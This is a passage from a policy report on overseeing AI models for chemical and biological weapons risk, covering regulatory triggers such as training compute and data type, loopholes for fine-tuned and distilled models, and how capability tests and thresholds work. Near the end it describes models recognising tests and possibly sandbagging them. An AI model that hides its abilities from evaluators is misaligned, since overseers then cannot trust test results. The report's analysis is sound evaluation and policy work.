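The phage experiment supports the point about testing, because 269 of the 285 genomes the team built did not work. But it also shows a weakness in the argument, because a competent laboratory can test 285 designs, at least when the test is as quick as it is for phages. Rivera himself expects better models to reduce how much testing is needed, perhaps soon, and he thinks it is safer to catch a threat at the design stage than after someone has built it. Screening is also one of the last checks before a physical hazard exists,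 and protein design is making it harder to do.

The developers have the stronger argument on structure predictors and on most protein-design and small-molecule models, because the benefits to medicine are large and the link to a weapon is remote. In their index, RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience also found no need for immediate action on half of even the most advanced tools.

Their argument for publishing the weights is much weaker for a model that predicts how a pandemic pathogen could escape immunity. The threat is easy to state, and only the few people who already have laboratories could use the prediction. The cost of running a controlled service for such tools is a better reason for governments to help pay for it than for developers to publish the weights.

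## Choosing the criterion that brings a model under oversight

An office that oversees AI models needs a trigger, meaning a criterion in a law or policy that determines which models it must examine. Five triggers are in use or under discussion: the amount of computation used in training, the type of training data, the model's measured capability, the size of the developer, and the developer's own claims about the model.

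SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI models, requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the department must consider whether developers can find out before training that the law will apply to them, how complicated it is to find out, and whether anyone else can check. These considerations are part of what makes a trigger workable, but for CBRN risk an office also has to ask whether the trigger picks out the dangerous models. None of the five triggers does well on all four counts.

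Training compute is the best way to decide which general-purpose models to examine, but the type of data is a better guide for biological models. Measured capability should then mostly decide what happens to a model, with compute and data type as supplements. Current law relies heavily on compute, and the one US federal trigger written for biological models ended in January 2025.

### Training compute

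Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model. The standard estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the compute, N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens, the small units of data the model learns from. For a chatbot, a token is a short word or part of one. For the Evo genome models, it is a single letter of DNA. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights afterwards.

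The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 9.3 trillion tokens:

6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

Evo 1 has 7 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9) ≈ 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report a model to the government if its training took more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it used "primarily biological sequence data" (Federal Register, 2023). Training Evo 2 took about 22 times the biological threshold and about one forty-fifth of the general one. Evo 1 is below both. Both models are also below the EU's main threshold of 10^25.

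The formula is too rough for close cases. It gives 1.008 × 10^23 operations for the smaller Evo 2, which has 7 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens, and that is less than 1% above the biological limit. A rule based on compute therefore has to specify exactly which operations count.

A bigger problem is that compute is a poor guide to a biological model's dangerous capabilities. Evo 1, which falls under every compute limit, produced most of the working genomes in King and colleagues' phage experiment. A much smaller model trained on human viruses, which the developers of both Evo models excluded from their training data, could be more worrying than either, and no compute limit would cover it.

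Compute is an easy criterion to apply. Developers have to budget for it before training starts, so they know early whether the rule applies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three practical advantages: large training runs need visible infrastructure, governments can restrict access to the chips, and operations can be counted.

Checking the count is harder. Ansari points out that the EU, and the US under order 14110, relied on figures that developers reported, with no independent technical way to verify them. Cloud companies' billing records would help, because they already show how many chips a customer used and for how long. But those records don't cover a developer's own machines, and one company's records won't reveal a job that the customer split between several providers.

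Order 14110 also required owners of very large computing clusters to report them, which might have exposed a developer who did not disclose a big training run. This check would have been almost useless for biology because it applied only to clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, a cluster of that size could train the largest Evo 2 model in about six hours. A cluster one hundredth the size, which nobody had to report, could do it in 26 days. Real clusters run well below full speed, but even a training run of a few months is practical.

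### The triggers now in law

| Instrument | Status | What brings a model in | Does it cover Evo 2? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US order 14110 | Rescinded January 2025 | Over 10^26 FLOP, or over 10^23 with mainly biological sequence data | Yes, on compute |
| EU AI Act | In force | A general-purpose model; extra duties above 10^25 FLOP | Probably not |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A "foundation model" over 10^26 FLOP; extra duties if the developer's yearly revenue is over $500 million | No |
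| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | As in California, with an exemption for academic research | No |
| US order 14409 | Signed June 2026; voluntary | Result on a classified test of cyber ability | No, and it is not a CBRN trigger |

President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Evo 2 came out the following month, so its developers never had to report it. They might have been exempt anyway, because the order required companies to report, rather than universities or research institutes.

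The EU's definition of a general-purpose model probably excludes genome models. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model must show significant generality and be able to competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, it should be able to generate language, or turn text into images or video, and a model that writes only DNA can't do either. The exclusion is arguable, because the annex that guides the Commission in designating high-risk general-purpose models mentions biological sequences as a type of input or output. But the annex applies only to models that already count as general-purpose.

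California counts a model as a foundation model only if it has broad training data, general output and a wide range of possible uses. The New York State Senate text sets the same conditions. Evo 2's data are broad in one sense, since they come from every kind of organism, but its output is DNA. Even if a court accepted it as a foundation model, its training compute is far too low for it to be covered.

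A specialised biological model can therefore fall outside every trigger in the table that is still in force, no matter how dangerous it is. The legislators were writing about chatbots and their successors, and their definition leaves out other models. They did not intend this gap as a judgement about biology.

### The type of data

Order 14110 was right to give biology its own, lower limit, but the wording was crude. The lower limit applied only to models trained on "primarily" biological data, so a developer who mixed biological sequences into a larger body of ordinary text would have faced only the general limit. Models that design small molecules mostly learn from chemical data, so the lower limit did nothing about chemical weapons. It would also have covered a large model of crop genomes with no connection to disease.

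The most developed alternative is in Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI’s RFI on Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI* (2024). The Center, advising the US government's AI Safety Institute, proposed that a biological model should receive scrutiny if it meets any one of three criteria:

- its developer claims that it has a capability of concern, such as designing virus variants that evade immunity;
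- its training data include highly sensitive biological data;
- its training compute is above 10^23 FLOP.

This proposal treats data as "highly sensitive" if they meet two conditions. First, they must concern a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, or one that somebody could reasonably be expected to modify into one that could. Second, they must bear on something that makes the pathogen dangerous, such as how it spreads, causes disease or resists treatment, or on evading the screening of DNA orders. The Center wants most other biological data to stay open.

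Training data is a much better guide to the danger than compute. A criterion based on it covers a small model with a worrying speciality and leaves out a huge model of plant proteins, unless that model exceeds the compute limit. A developer also knows before training what data it plans to use.

The Center's list mainly covers data on what pathogens do, such as measurements of how a genetic change affects immune escape, so a genome model trained only on the sequences of human viruses might not meet the data criterion. The Center says its definition may be too narrow, because models can sometimes do well on tasks that their training data did not cover. The list's most obvious omission is whole genomes of viruses that infect humans, and these should be added, at least for the families with pandemic potential.

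Outsiders would have trouble checking compliance. The Center asks the government to develop tools that detect sensitive data in a training set, which shows that regulators can't yet rely on them. For now, an office would have to ask developers for a list of their datasets and accept most of what they reported. The office would still get more information than it does today, and submitting a false list would be a definite violation that it could punish.

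### The developer's own claims

Although the claims criterion lets developers decide whether to bring themselves under oversight, it makes more sense in biology than it would elsewhere, because the useful ability and the dangerous one are often the same. A team that builds a model to predict which virus variants will escape a vaccine will want to publish how well the model performs. The Center notes that developers' ordinary performance tests can therefore also serve as evidence of risk. An office can find such claims with almost no effort by reading a paper's abstract.

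A developer can avoid the trigger by keeping quiet. The Center expects many developers to be reluctant even to test for dangerous capabilities, partly because of the stigma. Epoch AI's count of published risk assessments showed that silence is already normal. Developers also tend to make their claims in the same week they release the weights, when the office can no longer do much.

Claims are more useful earlier, in applications for funding. An applicant has to tell the funder what the model is supposed to do, and has an incentive to make it sound capable. The Center suggests that biosecurity and AI experts review the project at this stage, based on the abilities they can reasonably expect the finished model to have. This review costs far less than testing the model later, and can stop a bad project before anyone has spent money on it. It works only if the funder requires it, so the Center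 wants private funders to require it too.

### Measured capability

A trigger based on what a model can do is the most direct of the five. President Trump's order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), uses one for cyberattacks. Agencies develop a classified test of cyber ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides how well a model must do to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they share the model with other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

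The order does not cover CBRN weapons, but an office could use its method for them. Keeping the test secret has an advantage here, because a public test of weapons knowledge can itself become a guide to building weapons. Secrecy would also let the government check answers about nuclear weapons against classified designs.

A secret threshold has serious drawbacks, though. A developer cannot tell in advance whether its model will cross it, and nobody outside the government can check the government's decision. The Congressional Research Service adds that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the criteria are too narrow.

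Using capability as the entry point is also circular, because an office would have to test every model to find out which ones it should test. That is feasible for a dozen leading chatbots. For biological models, the Johns Hopkins Center judged in 2024 that regular expert testing before release was infeasible, because there are so many models and most of their developers have little money. Nobody can measure a model's capability until the model exists, and by then its weights may already be published.

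So capability works better as a second test, applied after compute. The EU's AI Act roughly follows this structure. Its heavier duties apply to general-purpose models with "high impact capabilities", and a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to have them. Evidence about the model can then confirm or rebut that presumption.

### The size of the developer

California and New York both use revenue alongside compute to decide which developers carry the heavier duties. To count as a "large frontier developer", a company and its affiliates must together have had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Revenue is easy to establish from a company's accounts. California's legislators said they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

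Revenue is a reasonable basis for assigning paperwork but a poor way to find dangerous models. A new company with billions from investors and few customers can train a leading model while its revenue is still small. New York's original act instead covered developers that spent more than $5 million on compute for one model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Compute spending is a better indicator of what a developer can build, but unfortunately the amended version dropped it.

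In biology, a size test would exclude most of the field. New York also specifically exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research. This exemption has little effect while the compute limit is 10^26, because hardly any university could reach it. If New York added a lower limit for biological models, the exemption would exclude many of the developers the new limit was meant to cover.

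A better argument for focusing on the developer is that a rule about an organisation covers everything it does. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for some oversight of this kind because a company can make a system more capable without training a new model. Such oversight would be a sensible addition for the few companies that run the leading chatbots and agents, but it would not help with a small laboratory that has one unusual model.

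### Models made from other models

Many new models start from an existing one, and most triggers handle these derivatives badly.

Fine-tuning takes so little compute that a limit on new training will almost never apply to it. For example, fine-tuning Evo 1 on a billion tokens would take about 4.2 × 10^19 operations, one three-hundredth of the compute used in its original training and less than one two-thousandth of the old biological limit. The Johns Hopkins Center reports that within weeks of Evo 1's open release, a third party had altered the model in a way that undid one of its developers' precautions.

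California and New York try to close this gap by adding the compute used in the original training run to that used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material change. Cooley notes that later training could therefore push a model over 10^26 even if the first run stayed below it.

But the duties fall on a "frontier developer", which the text defines as someone who has used, or intends to use, the required amount of compute to train the model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) likewise describes frontier developers as those that have trained a frontier model or started to. Suppose a start-up downloads an open-weight model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and fine-tunes it for a few thousand dollars. On a plain reading, the start-up is not a frontier developer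 even though the result is a frontier model. This is not entirely settled, as Cooley still advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the law applies to them.

The EU has a similar gap. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes responsible for it as a new model only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute, and almost all fine-tuning uses far less.

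Distillation is another way around a compute limit. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model acquires much of the large one's ability for a fraction of the compute. According to JD Supra, the first version of New York's RAISE Act also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million. The March 2026 amendments removed that provision to bring the act into line with California's. The two states now have nearly the same definition, but neither law has a provision written for distilled models.

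A data trigger covers fine-tuning better because it can apply to every training run, regardless of size. Anyone who trained an existing model on the listed pathogen data would come under oversight, whether they built the original or downloaded it. The trigger wouldn't cover a chatbot distilled from a more capable one, since the sensitive knowledge could pass through ordinary-looking text. For distilled models, the old New York provision is the better template, perhaps without the $5 million minimum.

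### Gains made after training

A model can become more capable even if nobody retrains it. Goemans and colleagues, of Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describe three ways this happens.

A limit on training computation does not count the computation a model uses to answer, which users can increase to get better results. With one such technique, a model of only 4 billion parameters performed about as well as o3-mini, a much stronger OpenAI model. The open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally better Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text.

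Someone can also build a system around the model. Google's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to find a previously unknown software vulnerability. In biology, a chatbot and a protein-design program might each meet none of the triggers for oversight, so nobody would have reason to assess the two together.

Finally, a user may have data the developer lacked, such as classified weapons data or unpublished data on pathogens. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised datasets improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would. If a gain that large applied to dangerous tasks, a model trained with 10^23 operations would perform like one trained with 10^26. Such a large gain is probably not typical, but even a hundredfold gain would close the gap between Evo 2 and the general limits.

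The evidence comes mostly from mathematics, coding and computer security, where a program can try many answers and check which one works. Checking a biological design usually requires a laboratory, so extra computation may help less. Goemans and colleagues also want to add to the oversight of models rather than abandon it. An office should be able to reopen its decision when something important changes, such as when a provider connects its model to biological tools. It can't do that if the trigger operates only once, at the end of training.

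### Limits that age

Two trends make a fixed compute limit less accurate every year, and they pull in opposite directions.

The largest training runs double in size about every six months, according to Ansari, which makes them about 64 times as large after three years. As a result, more and more models pass a fixed limit, including many that are no longer among the best. People who want the limit to cover only frontier models therefore want to raise it, and Ansari cites a recommendation to move the EU's from 10^25 to 10^26.

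Meanwhile, developers need fewer operations each year to match a given model. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use an estimate that better methods make each operation 2.8 times as productive every year. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations. After three years at that rate, a developer could match it with about 9 × 10^23, well below the EU's limit. Chips also improve by a factor of about 1.4 a year, so the cost of matching GPT-4 would fall about sixtyfold over those three years.

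Gundlach and colleagues go further and argue that extra compute itself buys less and less. They use this formula for a language model's average error in predicting text:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The error is 1.84 at the EU's limit of 10^25 operations and 1.80 at California's limit of 10^26, a difference of only about 2%. This probably understates the difference in practice, since a small change in average error can hide a large change in a difficult skill. The paper also leaves open whether the result holds for models trained by reinforcement learning or on AI-written text. In its own data, the gap between cheap and leading models narrowed in comparisons by price, but not clearly in comparisons by size.

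For CBRN risk, the falling cost of training a model with a given ability matters more than which developers are at the frontier. A model that can help somebody make a weapon can still do so after better models come out. An office should therefore not raise the threshold for oversight just because more developers have reached it, and should lower it if testing shows that smaller models have become dangerous.

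For California's yearly review, by contrast, the department must recommend definitions that keep the law focused on models "at the frontier". The legislators did acknowledge in their findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose a catastrophic risk and that this may require another law.

It also matters who can change the limit. Order 14110 told the Secretary of Commerce to update the limits regularly, which an official can do in months. In California, the department can only recommend changes, and the legislature has to make them, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General adjust which developers the law covers, but legislators removed that power, according to a California State Assembly analysis. There are good democratic reasons for keeping such decisions with elected members, but it means the limit will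 probably stay at 10^26 for years after the evidence has changed.

### Why compute is still the best first filter for general-purpose models

The best defence of keeping compute as a criterion despite these failures comes from Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He concedes that regulating according to capabilities and risks would be more direct. But people often discover a model's capabilities only after training it, or even after releasing it, and by then someone may have stolen the model or used it to do harm. Compute is a poor substitute for knowing what a model can do, but it is available as a measure before training.

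A threshold based on the size of the training run also keeps the burden small. Belfield expected a rule at the frontier to affect only five to ten of the world's biggest companies, and expected the few developers capable of a run that size to do one only once or twice a year. A company that can pay for such a run can pay for an assessment. Developers below the threshold don't need a lawyer to tell them whether the rule applies, as they would under a vague rule about "dangerous" models.

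He acknowledges that his case depends on more compute remaining the main source of progress. He says his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms or new ways of spreading out training changed that. The gains that Goemans and colleagues describe have weakened this assumption but not overturned it, because the same improvements usually make the largest models better too, and new dangerous abilities are still likely to appear in those models first.

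This is enough to justify using compute to decide which general-purpose models to examine, as long as nobody treats low compute as proof of safety. A model over the limit could leave oversight quickly if tests found nothing worrying, which would also make it easier to keep the limit low as more developers pass it. The office also needs the power to call in a model below the limit on other evidence, such as a distilled model scoring as well as the model it was distilled from. Belfield's argument does not extend to specialised biological models, because they have many developers, often with little money, who can build something dangerous with very little compute.

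## Testing whether a model crosses a threshold

Once a trigger brings a model under oversight, testers have to find out what it can do. They usually begin by describing a threat and defining the level of ability that would make it serious. They then try to get the best performance they can from the model, give it sets of questions, ask experts to seek dangerous help from it, and sometimes run trials with human participants. The developer or a regulator uses the results to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold.

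This procedure can still show with little effort that a weak model is below the threshold. It can't show that the leading general-purpose models are unable to help a novice, because these models now outscore experts on the questions testers used to show this. OpenAI and Anthropic treat their best models as having crossed the lower of their two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. It is less clear whether any model has reached the higher one, and that judgement depends heavily on a few experts.

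### From a threat to a threshold

A threat model describes specifically how harm could happen, including who attacks, what kind of weapon they use, and which parts of the work the AI does. Google DeepMind, for example, identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and then defines the smallest set of abilities a model would need for each. That set becomes a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its protections. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve company policies, nine of which use capability thresholds.

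A threshold could instead limit risk directly, for example by setting a maximum probability of a mass-casualty attack. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, by Schuett, Williams and colleagues, advises against basing release decisions on such limits. With no record of AI-assisted attacks, any estimate of that probability would be mostly guesswork, while testers can at least check whether a model performs a task.

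In the table below, Anthropic's definitions come from *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's policy, and from ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of how the policy changed. The other definitions come from METR.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model must be able to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Significantly help them make or obtain, and use, chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
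| Anthropic CB-2 | Developers of a novel weapon | Stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel chemical or biological weapon |
| OpenAI High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Meaningfully help them create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI Critical | Experts, or nobody | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process through connected equipment without human intervention |
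| Google DeepMind CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Add to expected harm at a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI |

CB-1 and OpenAI's High threshold describe nearly the same ability. OpenAI must have strong safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and it needs them during development too if the model reaches Critical. Google DeepMind's threshold is harder to test because it refers to expected harm, so a tester has to estimate how often people would attack as well as what the model can do.

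OpenAI's 2021 baseline has the advantage of excluding rival models released since then. If developers could count those models as part of the baseline, each new model would seem to add almost nothing, even if all of them together had made attacks much easier. The comparison with today's tools matters more when a regulator asks what restricting one model would achieve.

Anthropic's earlier thresholds, CBRN-3 and CBRN-4, covered all four kinds of weapon. Its later ones, CB-1 and CB-2, cover only chemical and biological weapons, as do OpenAI's. An office that relied on the two companies' ratings could miss the kind of radiological uplift that Gupta and colleagues found, so it needs a radiological threshold of its own.

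Developers can also change a threshold's wording. CB-2 used to refer to help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy, a model must be able to substitute for world-leading experts to reach CB-2. That sounds harder to meet, though Anthropic calls the change a clarification. The company described the new wording in a May 2026 system card. In June, it judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but said that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Under the old wording, that model looks much closer to the threshold. When a developer rewords a threshold, an office should ask for the result under both versions.

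### Getting the model's best performance

Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability during a test. Poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, so a developer in a hurry to launch has little reason to look for the mistake. Only seven of the twelve policies in METR's comparison commit to elicitation.

Refusals are one obstacle to measuring a model's capabilities. In October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for approved biology organisations that has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but refuses fewer questions. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), Astra refused 29.2% of the questions on a test of biorisk knowledge and scored 63.3%, while Rosalind refused 9.4% and scored 78.3%. A tester who relied on Astra's score would therefore have underestimated how many of the questions the model could answer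 correctly.

OpenAI corrects for refusals by counting each one as a right answer. That raised Rosalind's score to 85.0%, above the 80% that OpenAI uses as an indication of High capability. The method probably overstates the model's knowledge, but in a safety test, overestimating is better than underestimating. SecureBio, which tests models for several developers, instead leaves refused questions out of the score.

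How testers score refusals can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and refuses 30. Its raw score is 50%. SecureBio's method excludes refusals and gives 71%, while OpenAI's counts them as correct and gives 80%. Testing a version without safeguards avoids most of this problem, so testers need access to one.

Tools and computing budgets also affect scores. OpenAI lowered GPT-6 Astra's score on one SecureBio test from 61.6% to 59.2% because the model had used web search and the models in the comparison had not. In a computational biology task used for CB-2, Anthropic allowed its model a million tokens, which cost $50 at Claude Fable 5.1's price. The human participants had two to three hours, which would cost several hundred dollars at a specialist's rate of pay. A serious attacker could spend far more than $50. Developers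 should therefore report how the score changes as the budget grows, because a score still rising at the largest budget does not show the model's limit.

### Questions, experts and trials

Testers start with question sets because they are cheap and can be repeated on every new version. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), the troubleshooting questions that Zhang and colleagues also gave to novices. According to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, the test targets knowledge that is needed for competent laboratory work but rarely found through web searches. Leading developers share it through the Frontier Model Forum, so it is the nearest thing to a common measure.

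Developers also have their own sets of tests. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists tests on protocols, troubleshooting and biorisk knowledge, along with tasks in which the model predicts biological results. For OpenAI's newest models, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests for the High threshold from those for the Critical threshold.

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get harmful help from a model and can explore things that no fixed list of questions covers. OpenAI gave two leading experts in pandemic science a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. According to the company's account, quoted in Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the experts used minimal, open-ended prompts to imitate a non-specialist attacker looking for ideas. They found that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into new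 threats.

This is mildly reassuring about novices, but OpenAI's Critical threshold mainly concerns help for experts. A skilled biologist who worked with the model for a week might get much more help from it than someone typing short prompts, and the exercise did not test that.

Another test examined whether GPT-6.2 Astra could run laboratory work by itself. Sequitur Research, an outside firm, gave the model a simulated project that used harmless organisms and would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to design the experiment, operate instruments and recover from mistakes without further guidance. OpenAI says it has not yet set a threshold for what result would be worrying. It should set one before testing the next model, because a threshold chosen afterwards is easy to fit to the score.

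Human trials like the one by Hong and colleagues come closest to measuring uplift, but even they cover only part of an attack. Guerra told RAND that the end-to-end risk is very hard to test, so researchers rely on "snapshots" of separate stages.

### Why ruling a capability out is harder

A question set is better at showing that a model lacks an ability than at showing that it is dangerous. A model that can't explain why a routine experiment failed is unlikely to guide a novice through an attack, so a low score used to be good evidence of safety. A high score removes that evidence but doesn't prove that the model could help someone complete an attack.

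Leading models have scored high on the VCT for some time. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, scored 48%. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives about 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, and 21.6% for experts. The model scored about the same on a revised version that makes shortcuts harder, so shortcuts probably don't explain the result. The VCT can still rank leading models, but it can no longer show that a leading model is below a risk threshold.

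Anthropic had the same problem with its own tests. Claude Mythos Preview reached the top of the scale on many of them, according to *Section 2*, from the same notes on Anthropic's policy. The company now relies less on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. That is sensible when the tests have stopped working, but it makes the decision harder for outsiders to check.

One convincing success is enough to show that a model has an ability. To rule the ability out, a tester has to show that no reasonable choice of prompts, tools and user would produce a success. Even many failures leave room for doubt. If n independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is

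p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If ten out of ten attempts fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. It takes about 300 failures in a row to bring that limit below 1%, and no developer has hundreds of specialists attempting a novel weapon. The calculation also assumes that the attempts resemble what a real attacker would do.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* reports Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 could often tell tests from real use, even when its written reasoning did not mention this. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

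Researchers call it sandbagging when a model deliberately does badly on a test. A model can recognise a test without sandbagging. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator thezvi suspects sandbagging because the biology results disagreed: OpenAI's tests showed little progress, SecureBio found both gains and losses, and Sequitur found large improvements. But these tests measured different skills, so their results could easily disagree without any sandbagging. A better check would be to hide equivalent questions in ordinary-looking work and see whether the score rises. Until somebody does this, a low score from a model that recognises tests deserves less trust than the same score from an older model.

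### What precaution does to the burden of proof

Because of this uncertainty, developers have used precautionary classification, treating a model as over a threshold when they cannot show that it is below. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model gave the kind of uplift its policy addressed, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). In July 2025 OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and run software, as High for biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

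Normally, whoever wants a restriction has to show that a danger exists. A precautionary approach instead applies the safeguards until the developer shows that the model lacks the dangerous ability. That makes sense when proof would take longer than a model's commercial life. But the model may refuse legitimate users' questions, and this is hard to reverse because it's so difficult to show that a model lacks the ability. Once the safeguards are in place, the developer also has less reason to pay for an expensive trial that would show whether the model needs them.

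The leading developers apply much less precaution at the higher threshold. Anthropic called its finding that Mythos 5 was below CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", but did not treat the model as CB-2. It also judged Claude Opus 5, in July 2026, and Claude Mythos 5.1, in September, to be CB-1 but not CB-2. In November, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller related model, Sol, as High rather than Critical, and said it was beginning to prepare for Critical.

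One reason for the difference is that the controls needed at the higher threshold would be more disruptive. Another is that there is weaker evidence that models can replace the best specialists. But the harm from a wrong decision would also be greater. An office should say in advance how much doubt is enough to trigger the stronger controls. Otherwise the developer will decide while under pressure to launch.

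### Who runs the tests

Developers do most of the testing. They know how to get good performance from their models, but they also profit from a quick launch. OpenAI and Anthropic have both rated their best models above the lower threshold, so their ratings don't look purely self-interested. The higher threshold is a harder test of their independence, and Anthropic's evidence on it for Mythos 5.1 was limited. Three experts gave feedback on the model's help with chemical weapons. Anthropic let outside organisations examine a similar version for other risks, such as autonomy, but disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological risks.

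The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, also test leading models. Their involvement in a release does not necessarily mean they examined CBRN risk. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, includes AISI's work on whether the model behaves as intended and how well people can monitor it. An office should ask which risks a government tester covered.

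Outside firms supply much of the biological expertise. SecureBio, for example, had good access when it assessed GPT-6.2 Astra. It received several versions of the model, including one without biological safeguards. It chose its own methods, though OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance. SecureBio got access on 26 October 2026, gave preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before release. It found a weakness in the model's refusals, and OpenAI supplied a corrected version.

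Eighteen days is long enough to run question sets and let specialists probe the model, but far too short for a laboratory trial. The developer also decides whether a testing firm gets access to its next model, which gives the firm a reason to soften its criticism. A firm can help protect its independence by publishing its own report, as SecureBio did, but a legal right of access would protect it more.

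Governments rely on the same small group of specialists. SecureBio (2026) says the EU's AI Office chose it to develop biological tests, after an earlier contract from CAISI. Sharing expertise this way saves time, but if SecureBio's tests miss a danger, a company and two governments could all miss it. OpenAI and Anthropic could provide up to two thirds of the funding that Hindustan Times reports for Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab. If the lab tests their models, the government should make sure that the companies have no say in what the lab tests or publishes.

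Hazardous material makes outside checking harder. OpenAI kept the specific findings of its two pandemic experts within the testing group because publishing them could draw attention to dangerous ideas. That was reasonable, but readers have to take the conclusion on trust. A government reviewer with secure facilities could read the full record and publish only whether it supports the developer's rating.

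### Results that regulators cannot compare

The EU's AI Act already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce biological risks. A voluntary code of practice explains how to do this, which includes defining measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, with at least one tier that the model has not reached. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from October 2026, finds that providers still have wide discretion over how they test and report.

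GovAI identifies three problems. Providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, so the AI Office has trouble comparing their results. Providers also concentrate on the standard public version of a model and pay less consistent attention to other versions, such as those for trusted users. Finally, the Office has little information about how providers monitor and respond to new biological risks, before or after release.

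The report makes nine recommendations, five of which it treats as priorities:

- test the versions that trusted users receive;
- set up monitoring, escalation and incident reporting after release;
- report how well safeguards work against biological misuse;
- attach a named response to each capability threshold;
- report biological uplift in a standard format.

The first matters for models such as GPT-Rosalind-6, which gives approved users answers that GPT-6 Astra would refuse. The third also needs an agreed measure, and GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* points out that none exists yet. The fourth would make it much harder for a company to announce that a model had crossed a threshold and only then decide what to do about it.

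The standard format should probably come first, since it takes little effort and would reveal differences like the three ways of scoring refusals. It should cover the model version, tools, budget, treatment of refusals and human baseline. The tests should stay flexible, because a compulsory test would soon become as uninformative as the VCT. Some of the recommendations need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised code. GovAI belongs to the consortium developing CBRN tests for the Office, so it has an interest in more testing. But the problems it describes are visible in the companies' own results.

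### Testing biological models

Biological models have no equivalent of this system, and few people have worked out how to test them for danger. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines how the protein model ESM3 could contribute to developing a biological weapon. It argues that the providers of ESM3 and similar models should have to assess and reduce the risk.

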